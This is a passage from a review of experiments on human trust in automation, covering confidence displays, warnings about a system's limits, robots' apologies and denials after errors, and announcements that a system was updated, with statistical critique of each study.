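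The benefit depends on the displayed confidence being accurate. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time whatever confidence it displays, a pilot who follows it only when the displayed confidence is high will be right in less than 78 per cent of cases. She would be right in 80 per cent if she always followed it.

Later work has not always found a benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Showing them the automation's confidence did not improve their accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but showing them more of its reasoning did improve their accuracy. The paper suggests that confidence information may help mainly when people have another task and less time to check the advice. That would fit pilots, who must keep flying the aircraft while they deal with ice.

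Busy people may also have little attention to spare for a display. The US Army's aeromedical laboratory gave 24 aviators several simulated tasks and automation that could take over some of the tasks. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) report in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that displays explaining what the automation was doing and why increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation, but did not significantly increase trust. Letting the aviators choose when to hand over a task improved their reliance on the automation more than explaining it did. A single confidence level may be easier to use under pressure than a running explanation, but these experiments did not compare the two directly.

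### Limits described before first use

Operators can also learn about a system's limits before they start using it, when they have time to take them in. Kraus and colleagues examined this in two driving-simulator studies with a car that could drive and overtake by itself on a motorway. The first study, with 31 participants, did not compare the effects of prior information. It tracked participants' trust through take-over requests and a malfunction. In a take-over request, the car reached the limits of what it was designed to do and handed back control. After the malfunction, it signalled, slowed and stopped at the side of the road.

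Participants played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. Among those who had no malfunction, average trust grew from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the seventh manoeuvre, with a brief dip after the first take-over request. In the other group, the malfunction lowered trust from 5.69 to 5.06, but trust was back at 5.74 one manoeuvre later. By the seventh manoeuvre, trust did not differ significantly between the groups. A second take-over request at the end of the drive lowered both groups' trust again, and it had not recovered by the last rating, though there was little time left.

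The second study, with 47 participants, added prior information. Half the participants learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Some people in each half then had a malfunction during the main drive, between the third and fourth ratings:

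| Group | Third rating | Fourth rating | Fifth rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, full information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, little information | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, full information | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Kraus and colleagues conclude that prior information prevented the dip in trust. The dip was statistically significant in the group of 11 with little information and not in the group of 12 with full information, but this does not establish that the two groups differed. A direct comparison, calculated from the published averages and test results, gives a *t* statistic of about 1.6, below the roughly 2.1 needed for significance. Trust also dipped slightly at the fourth rating among informed drivers who had no malfunction. Kraus and colleagues think a longer questionnaire at that point may have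 made people more critical.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice stop, because the same people had both. In the first study, all participants had experienced a malfunction in practice without an explanation, and their trust still dipped when another occurred. This suggests that the explanation mattered more, but the two studies used different participants and slightly different procedures.

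If the information did prevent the dip in trust, the drivers may have been calibrating their trust well. A driver who already expects occasional stops learns little from one. For example, if she knows that the car completed 90 out of 100 similar manoeuvres in testing, one malfunction should barely change her estimate that it will complete about 90 per cent of them.

Participants in the full-information groups, however, learned why the car might stop but not how often. Their trust before the main drive was also not significantly lower than that of the other participants (5.19 against 5.33), even though they had just heard that a white truck could confuse the sensors. Those who later had a malfunction reported expecting it more than uninformed drivers did, which suggests that they had taken in the warning. But a driver may expect a failure and still underestimate how common such failures are.

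A steady trust rating could therefore reflect either good calibration or overtrust. Kraus and colleagues could have distinguished the two by asking drivers how many of the next 100 manoeuvres would go wrong, or by checking whether informed drivers watched the road more closely near white trucks. They did neither, but they recommend that future studies measure behaviour. They also note that the malfunctions in their study were mild. A quick return of trust may be justified if the car stops safely after a fault, and the brief dip in trust does little harm either way.

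### When seeing the raw data helps

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, tested whether transparency helps only when it can reveal an error. In two experiments, 208 and 163 students decided whether to close a school, which they were to do if at least 6 inches of snow fell. A forecasting service predicted the snowfall, and its predictions led to the right decision either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Each student made ten decisions with the forecast alone and ten with the forecast and the raw data, which consisted of symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm and the wind.

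In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This represents a system that uses its data properly but cannot predict a chaotic world. In the second, the raw data matched the snow that later fell, so a wrong forecast conflicted with the data beside it. This represents a faulty algorithm, whose errors a careful user could catch. At 70 per cent reliability, showing the data had these effects:

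| Measure | Data agreed with the forecast | Data agreed with the actual snow |
|---|---|---|
| Trust on seeing a forecast (1 to 6) | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| Trust after learning the outcome (1 to 6) | +0.33 | +0.52 |
| Overall trust after ten decisions (1 to 6) | No significant change | +0.45 |
| How often students followed the forecast | No significant change | Less often |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No significant change |

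In the first experiment, the raw data increased trust from one forecast to the next but gave students no way to identify the wrong ones. In the second, students appropriately followed the forecasts that were 70 per cent reliable less often, but their decisions were no more accurate, so they must have rejected some good forecasts as well as bad ones. When the forecasts were 90 per cent reliable, the data made almost no difference to overall trust or to how often students followed them. Short reports that several students found the symbols confusing, and nobody had told them how the symbols translated into inches of snow.

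The choice of forecasts, rather than the raw data, may have caused the fall in accuracy in the first experiment. The forecasts that came with data were a different set from those that came without, and students were especially reluctant to follow forecasts of exactly 6 inches. Suppose a student ignores the data, always keeps the school open at 6 inches and closes it at 7 or more. With the 90 per cent service, she would make nine correct decisions out of ten in the set without data but only seven in the set with data. With the 70 per cent service, she would make eight and seven.

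If the second experiment used the same lists, the conflicting data may have helped students enough to cancel this disadvantage. The difference in accuracy between the two experiments was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07), so this is only a possibility. A new experiment could test it by showing the same forecasts to two groups of students, one with the data and one without.

Students in both experiments tended to think that forecasts with raw data were more accurate. In the first, this transparency made the forecasts seem more accurate to 55 per cent of students, although forecasts with and without raw data were equally accurate.

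The students were better at estimating how often the forecasts were wrong. In the first experiment, their average estimate of the error rate was 32 per cent for the 70 per cent service and 16 per cent for the 90 per cent service. Short counts the second figure as an overestimate, but the students had seen only 20 forecasts, with six errors from the less reliable service and two from the more reliable one. For those counts, the beta-binomial rule with a uniform prior gives 32 and 14 per cent, so the students' estimates were close to what their evidence justified.

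Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave people advice on uncrewed-vehicle missions that was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. According to Short's summary, more detailed transparency improved accuracy and reduced disuse of the less reliable advice, but not of the more reliable advice. It also narrowed the gap in trust between the two.

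That narrower gap could be good or bad, depending on what people were rating. If they were rating the advice alone, their trust had lost resolution, meaning it distinguished less well between good and poor advice. If they were rating the advice together with a display that helped them catch its errors, their higher trust may have been deserved. An operator may reasonably say she trusts a forecasting service more because its data lets her reject its forecasts when they are wrong. A single question about trust in "the system" doesn't show which of these people meant.

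### Higher trust is not better trust

More trust is not always a benefit, although researchers often report it as one. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), cited by Short, found that transparency increased trust by 0.81 standard deviations and dependence by 0.45. It also reduced errors, so the extra trust was at least partly justified. But when the automation failed, transparency increased trust by 1.12 and dependence by 0.92, compared with 0.72 and 0.22 in routine work. It also reduced errors less, by 0.44 compared with 1.02. People need to depend on automation less while it is giving wrong answers, so greater dependence at those times should count as a warning unless the experiment shows that it was appropriate.

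Averages can hide this problem. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its users accept 64 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones. After one explanation they accept 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones, while after another they accept 76 right answers but only 4 wrong ones. Both explanations could produce the same rise on a trust questionnaire, but only users given the second have learned when to trust the aid. Experimenters can detect the difference by counting how often people accept right and wrong advice separately. Gegoff and colleagues did this and found that people accepted correct advice more often when the automation was more reliable, but were no better or worse at rejecting its errors.

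## Experiments on apologies, explanations and promises after a failure

After a failure, an automated system can apologise, blame something else, explain what happened or promise to do better. Researchers call these responses trust repair messages. Most of them include no claim that anyone has changed the system, so they can raise an operator's trust without the system becoming more reliable.

### The standard experiment

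Experimenters let participants see a machine succeed, then make it fail, present a message and ask about trust again. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, used this design with 400 people and a robot co-worker in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, and the participant accepted or rejected each one after comparing its serial number with one on a monitor. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each error the robot gave an apology, a denial or a promise, depending on the group. In a fourth group it stayed silent, and in a fifth it made no errors. Participants rated their trust before and after each error.

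The group whose robot says nothing after its mistake is important because trust may recover by itself once the robot picks the right boxes again. Without this group, an experiment can show that one message works better than another, but not that either works better than silence.

An earlier warehouse experiment, Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), also included an explanation. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes how each kind of message might restore trust:

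| Message | Wording in the warehouse | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" | Expresses regret, so the person forgives |
| Denial | "something else must have gone wrong" | Shifts the blame, usually by misinforming the person |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number" | Gives a cause, so the person understands the failure |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | Turns attention from the past error to an expected improvement |

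The warehouse explanation identifies the error but not its cause, so it is a poor test of whether explanations work. Apologies also vary in content. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) lists six possible components of an apology, including an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise, so two experiments on "apologies" may have tested quite different messages.

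Regret is also hard to attribute to a machine. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, notes the objection that apologising requires beliefs and intentions. In the 400-person experiment, the effects of apologies and denials depended on how far participants thought the robot had a mind.

### Three errors in ten boxes

Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, explanations, promises and denials in another warehouse experiment, with 240 participants. Esterwood reports that after three errors, none of these messages had fully restored participants' view of the robot's ability or integrity. In a World Economic Forum article (2023), Robert says this supports the adage "three strikes and you're out". Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, and denials were the least effective.

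However, a message that fully restored trust would have made participants overtrust the robot. By the beta-binomial rule with a uniform prior, a person who has seen the robot pick seven right boxes and three wrong ones should expect it to pick correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent after ten right boxes.

The experiment also cannot show that the third error was decisive, because participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that the errors may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. *Having the Right Attitude* measured trust around each error and found that the messages made a significant difference only after the second error. With 100 people in five groups, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The effect of promises depended most on whether participants already liked the idea of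 working with robots.

In these experiments, the experimenters programmed the robot to fail again three boxes after each of its first two promises. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed lost more trust than one that had said nothing. This larger loss of trust seems reasonable, because the new failure is evidence that both the robot's promises and its work are unreliable.

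### Mixed results across the field

Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), found 22 studies by 2022. Some examined only combinations of messages or the conditions under which they work. The rest gave these results for each message alone:

| Message | Studies where it repaired trust | Studies where it did not | Studies where it damaged trust |
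|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Counting studies in this way can mislead, because a small study may miss a real effect. Of two studies on when to give an explanation, the one with 39 participants found that timing mattered and the one with 18 did not. Esterwood and Robert suspect that the second study had too few participants to detect the effect.

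The failures also differed between studies, and one study found that explanations worked less well after more severe failures. Denials may work only if people are unsure what happened. A denial worked in the study that described the failure in audio, but not in the one that showed it on video. Denials may have done so badly in the warehouse because participants could read the wrong serial number themselves.

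Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in all, that each included a group with no repair message. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that the messages had a statistically significant but small overall effect, which Esterwood called "not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best. The earlier review's poor count for explanations was therefore probably too pessimistic, although the two reviews covered different sets of studies.

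Compensation may be more effective than verbal responses. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), it was the most effective response to repeated failures. But compensation reduces the person's loss from a failure, so it can be sensible to keep using a machine even if it is no more reliable than before.

### Incompetence, priorities and deliberate choices

People who lose trust in a machine may doubt its competence or doubt that it serves their interests. Research on trust between people had found that apologies repair trust better after failures of competence, and denials after failures of integrity. Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, tested whether this also holds for an automated aid.

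Students played taxi drivers and chose customers with the help of an aid called TED, which was right 80 per cent of the time. In one block of 200 trials, messages attributed TED's 40 failures to incompetence, such as missing a traffic jam. In the other block, messages attributed the failures to TED's priorities, such as sending a customer to a driver with a better rating. After every failure, some students received an apology from TED and the others received a denial of responsibility.

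Among the 65 students analysed, those who received apologies rated their trust at 69.7 out of 100 after the competence failures and 61.6 after the integrity failures. Those who received denials rated it at 66.8 and 71.2, a difference that was not significant. So the pattern from human relationships held for apologies but not clearly for denials.

TED failed equally often in both blocks, so a difference in reliability cannot explain the 8-point gap. The gap may still be reasonable, because a driver who learns that the aid gives her customers to other drivers has learned something about its purpose, and an apology confirms it. The experiment does not show that any message repaired trust, because Quinn had no group without messages and asked about trust only at the end of each block.

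*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanations for the same failure. In two simulated military missions, 44 students followed a partner who was supposed to guide them around explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner later blamed a sensor too weak to detect the explosive in one mission, and in the other said it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time.

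Students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (concern for their interests) and its integrity (adherence to acceptable principles) from 1 to 5:

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
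| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the failure on an error raised all three ratings, though ability stayed well below its starting level. Admitting that the failure was a choice raised only the ability rating, and benevolence fell further. The results were much the same for the human and the robot.

The fall in perceived benevolence looks like good calibration, because a partner that has put speed ahead of safety once will probably do so again. The rise in perceived ability after the error explanation is harder to justify, because nobody had replaced the weak sensor and the partner was just as likely to miss the next explosive. Some students' comments suggest that they blamed the sensor rather than the partner, which shows a kind of functional specificity, but anyone following the partner's directions depends on both.

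Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion, though that cannot account for the difference between the two explanations. The students also had to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it, so the ratings do not show whether they would have chosen to follow it.

### Messages from people and from machines

Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found a difference between human and automated partners. In their online experiment, 121 people judged shortlists of job applicants over 12 rounds. Some thought a colleague had drawn up the shortlists, and others thought an automated system had. In rounds five to eight, the shortlists contained mostly men. Before round nine, participants read an apology for this and an assurance that the problem "has been solved".

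The biased shortlists damaged trust in the system less than trust in the colleague, the opposite of what Langer and colleagues had expected. The message also restored less trust in the system than in the colleague. This may be because people trusted the system less to begin with, so they had less trust to lose and regain. It may also be because people see bias in a colleague as intentional.

The two groups behaved almost identically. They accepted the colleague's shortlists 73 per cent of the time before the biased rounds, 27 per cent during them and 73 per cent afterwards. The figures for the system were 69, 28 and 69 per cent.

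This recovery is weak evidence about the effect of apologies, because the message claimed a fix and the shortlists did become balanced again, so participants could accept them on their merits. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what participants took "solved" to mean. Some may have imagined extra training for the colleague or a software correction for the system.

Other experiments mix apologies or explanations with repairs in the same way. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one long explanation attributes a wrong delivery to a smudged camera and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens. If this message restores more trust than an apology alone, the reason could be the detail or the cleaning. A clearer test would compare messages that mention no repair with one that reports a repair. A later experiment did this by comparing an apology,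 a denial and a promise with a model update.

### Why the same message works in one study and fails in another

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, treat apologies, explanations and promises as attempts at persuasion. They use the elaboration likelihood model from social psychology, which distinguishes two routes to changing an attitude. On the *central route*, a person thinks through the information in a message, such as a detailed account of why a sensor failed. On the *peripheral route*, the person responds to a simple cue, such as the word "sorry", without thinking much about it.

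Whether people take the central route, thinking through a message's content, depends on the person as well as the message. An operator dealing with three alarms may notice that a detailed explanation is polite without taking in the details. Pak and Rovira predict that trust restored by the central route will last longer and better survive later failures. Repetition should strengthen the effect of an informative message but weaken that of a bare apology.

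Esterwood and Robert conclude in their review that apologies work better soon after a failure. But in a simulated evacuation by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, the robot's messages worked when it gave them just before people decided whether to follow it again, and not straight after its mistake. Based on their model, Pak and Rovira suggest that the early messages did raise trust, but that the effect had faded by the time anyone measured it.

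The model is plausible, but so far it mostly explains results that were already known. The studies rarely measured how carefully people processed a message, so Pak and Rovira had to infer afterwards which route people had used, and they call their interpretations highly speculative. Researchers could test the model by giving the same message to busy and unhurried participants, then measuring trust both immediately and later. Even if the model passed this test, it would explain only what persuades people, and thinking carefully about a detailed explanation doesn't ensure that the explanation is true.

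### Whether restoring trust is a benefit

These experiments usually count higher trust as success. A serious objection is that an apology could raise trust without giving the operator any evidence. Suppose the dairy's pump controller displays an apology after every bad batch, whether the cause was a passing disturbance or a failing sensor. By Bayes' theorem, the apology should not change the operator's estimate of how likely either cause is. If it makes her trust the controller more and the sensor is failing, she could lose the next batch.

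The objection is weaker for explanations. If the controller fails when the milk arrives unusually warm, telling the operator so helps her decide when to take over. A promise could also be evidence if it came from a machine that learns from its mistakes and whose earlier promises had proved true.

Some people seem to distinguish a pleasant message from evidence of reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions after an error made participants feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct its mistake, while optimistic ones tended to accept a single error without asking for new evidence.

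Pak and Rovira reply that the purpose of trust repair is to calibrate trust accurately, not to maximize it. Kox and colleagues likewise see a fall in trust after a malfunction as useful, and see a role for repair messages when people trust a machine too little. Suppose the controller gets 95 batches in 100 right, but after one failure the operator expects it to get only 70 right. A message that raises her expectation to 85 cuts her error from 25 percentage points to 10.

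The same apology could have the same effect on an operator whose controller gets only 70 right. Her trust was accurate before she read the apology, and she would then overtrust the controller by 15 points. To use apologies safely, a designer would have to know both how reliable the machine is and how far each operator's trust has fallen. A designer who knows the machine's reliability could instead display its recent record, which would raise trust in the good controller without raising it in the bad one.

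An apology might still help by keeping the operator from switching to manual control, where she would learn nothing more about the controller. Later batches could then raise or lower her trust to match the controller's reliability, provided that another failure would not do too much harm. To test this, experimenters would need to present the same message from a reliable machine and an unreliable one, let people stop using either, and check whether they ended up relying on the reliable one.

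## Experiments on telling users that a system has been fixed or updated

Unlike an apology, a message that engineers have changed a machine gives people a reason to discount its earlier failures. The few experiments on such messages mostly concern AI systems and software updates, not repaired equipment. Researchers have also tested the effect of telling people that a system learns from its mistakes.

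### An update message after a run of errors

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared an update message with an apology, a denial, a promise and no message. Half of the 300 participants identified shapes and half identified animals, all with help from an AI. Each person saw 15 familiar items, such as a circle or a horse, and 15 unfamiliar ones, such as a shape the researchers invented or a markhor (a wild goat). The AI named each item, and the participant judged whether the name was right. The researchers never revealed the correct answers, so participants could check the AI only on the familiar items.

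The researchers scripted the AI to be 80 per cent accurate on the first ten items, 20 per cent on the next ten and 80 per cent on the last ten. The message came just before the last ten. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each set of ten, with 30 people per message in each task:

| | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust after the first ten items | 3.94 | 4.42 |
| Average trust after the second ten | 3.20 | 3.72 |
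| Final trust, update message compared with no message | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Final trust, update message compared with a promise | +0.67 | +0.75 |
| Final trust, update message compared with a denial | +0.95 | +1.06 |

The figures in the last three rows are adjusted for differences in people's earlier trust. Compared with silence, the update message raised trust by about as much as the errors had lowered it, and trust in the group that received it ended above its original level. Apologies came second, but their advantage was statistically significant only over denials. Promises did about as well as silence.

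The AI performed identically in every group after the message, so its performance cannot explain these differences. Participants said they expected a technical change to improve the AI, but some doubted that it could keep a promise. The update message also made some people less suspicious that the AI had been giving wrong answers on purpose. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the message attributed the errors to a faulty model that was no longer in use.

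Some of the extra trust was reasonable. Suppose the AI's errors fell evenly on familiar and unfamiliar items, and a participant saw it get 4 of 5 familiar items right, then 1 of 5, then 4 of 5. If she heard of no change, she should pool all 15 items, and the beta-binomial rule with a uniform prior gives an expected accuracy of 59 per cent. If she was certain that the update had replaced the old model, she should count only the last five, which gives 71 per cent. The first five items also justified 71 per cent, so she would have reason to end up trusting the AI more than she had at the start only if she believed that updated models are usually better than the originals.

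The AI did improve after the message, so the experiment shows how people respond to a true report, not whether a false one would mislead them. Some participants said the message persuaded them only because the AI then did better. Participants gave their final trust rating after ten more items, so it could reflect the message, the improvement or both. Pareek and colleagues recorded on each item whether people agreed with the AI, which could show whether the message changed behaviour immediately, but they analysed the message's effect only on the trust ratings.

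### Reported updates that changed nothing or made things worse

In a few experiments, researchers have told people about updates that were not improvements. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had drawn boxes around human faces. One group corrected the boxes and was told that the system would update itself with their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause made this more believable. The other group only marked each result right or wrong, and was told that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

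In fact the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. Accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for others and stayed at 80 for the rest. Among the 153 people analysed, those who gave corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. News of an update may not have caused the lower trust, because these people had also spent the session correcting the system's mistakes by hand, which may have made the mistakes more memorable.

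Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested the two explanations separately. They varied whether people corrected the boxes and, independently, whether people believed the system was updating. The system's accuracy never changed. Again, correcting boxes lowered trust, but believing in the updates had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

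This is the closest existing test of a false report, and its result is mildly reassuring. It differs considerably from a test of a maintenance report, though, because the system had not broken down before the supposed updates, so people had no failure to forgive. They also saw it make mistakes at the same rate after each supposed update, which was good evidence that the updates did nothing. A false report might still raise trust for the first few trials.

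Participants were poor at judging whether the system was changing. Its accuracy stayed constant in the face experiment, but people in every group thought it fell over time. Accuracy also stayed constant in two further experiments, which used a system that sorted texts by topic, but there people in every group thought it rose. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing a text's most relevant words feels like teaching the system one's own preferences, whereas correcting a box feels like fixing its mistakes.

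In *How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024), 27 people tested a car's voice control system that the researchers were secretly operating. Each person made three sets of ten requests, such as opening a window, and was told before the second and third sets that the system had been upgraded to a new version. The researchers set the accuracy of each version at 50, 70 or 90 per cent, in every possible order. If each participant had a different order, a third of the announced upgrades improved accuracy, a third left it unchanged and a third reduced it.

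Participants' estimates of how often the system was right followed the accuracy of the current version, not that of earlier ones. The word "upgraded" therefore did not stop them from noticing how the system performed, perhaps because it is easy to see whether a window has opened. The evidence is weak because there were so few participants (*p* = 0.049). All of them heard about upgrades, so the experiment also cannot show whether the announcement raised their estimates.

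### Improvements nobody announced

People who are not told about a real improvement may be slow to give the system credit for it. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, some participants who received no message said that the AI had lost their trust for good, although it was as accurate at the end as at the start. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes a similar reaction among people who knew the subject well enough to recognise the system's errors. It began badly and became more accurate, but 11 of 27 participants said they did not trust it at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen over time. One had noticed that it "got much better towards the end" but found its early mistakes too scandalous to forgive.

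Some users may not notice that a system has been updated. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people to find matches for historical portraits using facial recognition software. Over eight searches, the software switched at random between an older model and a newer, more accurate one. After each search, participants rated how similar the model seemed to the previous one. They could see how long the search had taken and how many results it had returned, but not how many of the results were right. According to the abstract, participants had difficulty noticing the updates and developed differing theories about what the software was doing.

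A person whose overall trust in a system is about right can still do worse if they don't notice that it has improved. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that an update that makes an AI more accurate can reduce the joint performance of the person and the AI if it conflicts with what the person has learned about the old version. This happens when the new version makes mistakes on cases that the old one got right.

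Suppose an aid is used on 100 cases and gets the 80 easy ones right and the 20 hard ones wrong. Its user has learned this, so she accepts its answers on the easy cases and does the hard ones herself, getting 15 of them right. Together they score 95. An update then makes the aid perfect on the hard cases but causes 10 errors on the easy ones. The aid's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but if the user carries on as before, the joint score falls to 85, because she accepts the 10 new errors and still does the hard cases herself. A message that the aid "is now more accurate" would be true but would not help her much. She needs to know that she can leave the hard cases to the aid and should start checking the easy ones.

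### Comparing the old version with the new

One way to provide that information is to show people both versions at work. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train a software agent to collect coloured balls on a board while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and corrected moves she disagreed with. The program then proposed a new version that fitted her corrections better, though some of these versions played worse overall.

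Participants in three groups watched the old and new versions of the agent play side by side, then chose which to keep. One group saw them play on the board where each participant had made corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. All three groups were told that updates could make the agent better or worse. A fourth group was told only that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new version.

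When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, people who saw the most revealing board rejected the update 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the board they had corrected. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people often assume an update is an improvement.

The choice of board offers another explanation. In the group that had to accept every update, 74 per cent of updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65 per cent improved it across all 18, so some updates must have helped on the corrected board and done harm elsewhere. A participant who saw the new version win on that board had evidence in its favour, but mistakenly assumed that the result would hold on other boards.

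Engineers can show users the most revealing case only if they know where the old and new systems differ. Solomon and colleagues could pick the board because they had already scored both versions on it. A single dramatic case could also make a good update look bad.

To support the idea that people trust updates by default, Solomon and colleagues cite a finding that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. They attribute it to a paper by Zhang and others, *Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems*, on pages 379 to 390 of the proceedings of a 2020 conference on intelligent user interfaces. The reference appears to be wrong, because the paper is not in the conference's contents list in dblp, a computer science bibliography (*25th IUI 2020*, 2020), and most of those pages belong to a study of charts that show data over time. A second paper they cite for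 this point, by Bansal and colleagues, is about how explanations affect the joint performance of people and AI. The finding may still be true, but these references do not establish it, and the people who tested the car's voice control did notice when an "upgrade" performed worse.

Updates can also change how a system explains itself. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested this by changing an AI's explanations halfway through a task while keeping its recommendations the same. In one experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few of them knew much about. In the other, they predicted whether borrowers would default on loans, a task for which most people have some idea of what matters.

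People noticed that the explanations had changed, but there was no reliable evidence that the change affected how often they took the AI's advice. On the loan task, their trust ratings rose when the new explanations fitted what they already believed about borrowers and fell when the explanations did not, partly because they thought the AI's accuracy had changed too. If a pump controller's new software gives reasons that sound more sensible to an operator, she may therefore rate it more highly even if it controls the pump exactly as before.

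### Watching a system learn and hearing that it learns

A system that learns from its errors is in effect repairing itself. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people think algorithms are worse than humans at learning from mistakes, which could explain why people give up on an algorithm after seeing it err. If so, evidence that an algorithm learns should make them more willing to use it. Researchers have provided this evidence either by letting people watch a system improve or by telling them that it has improved or can improve.

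*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 452 participants played the manager of a call centre and forecast the number of calls on a given day. Most of them first did eight practice rounds in which they also saw an adviser's forecast and then the true number. The adviser was either a software program or a human expert. For some participants, the adviser's error fell from 12.0 per cent in the first round to 4.5 per cent in the eighth. For others, it fluctuated around an average of 5.5 per cent and also ended at 4.5 per cent. Both groups received the same introduction to the adviser, so participants could learn of any improvement only by seeing it.

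In a ninth round with money at stake, the researchers measured how far people moved from their own forecast towards the adviser's:

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight given to the software | Weight given to the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Eight forecasts that did not improve | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Eight forecasts that steadily improved | 63.6% | 54.9% |

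People relied much more on the improving software than on the steady software, even though the improving software's average error over the eight rounds was higher, at 6.3 per cent. This was sensible, because an improving forecaster's latest errors are the best guide to its next one. People in an earlier test had an average error of 5.5 per cent. If their errors were independent of the adviser's, they should have given about 50 per cent weight to an adviser with the same average error, and about 60 per cent to one whose error had settled at 4.5 per cent. By this rough standard, people gave the improving software about the right weight and the steady software somewhat too little.

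Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told people about improvement without letting them see it. The first two of their seven studies confirmed that people think algorithms learn less well than humans. In the third, 400 people read about an algorithm or a psychologist that assessed personality. Some read only that 80 per cent of the assessments had been correct. Others read that the figure was 60 per cent over the first three months, 70 per cent over the first six and 80 per cent over the first year. The second description raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 out of 7 but did not change trust in the psychologist.

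In the fourth study, people could win a dollar by choosing the more accurate assessor. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7 per cent chose it over a psychologist. The share rose to 50.5 per cent when they read that the algorithm was 80 per cent accurate, and to 66.3 per cent when they also read how it had improved.

Reich and colleagues treat the two records as equally good, except that one also shows an ability to learn. But the six-month figure includes the first three months. If the algorithm got 60 per cent right in the first three months and 70 per cent over the first six, it must have got 80 per cent right in months four to six, assuming the same number of assessments each month. By the same reasoning, it got 90 per cent right in the second half of the year. A careful reader would therefore expect the improving algorithm to be more accurate from now on, and should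 trust it more whatever she thinks about machines' ability to learn.

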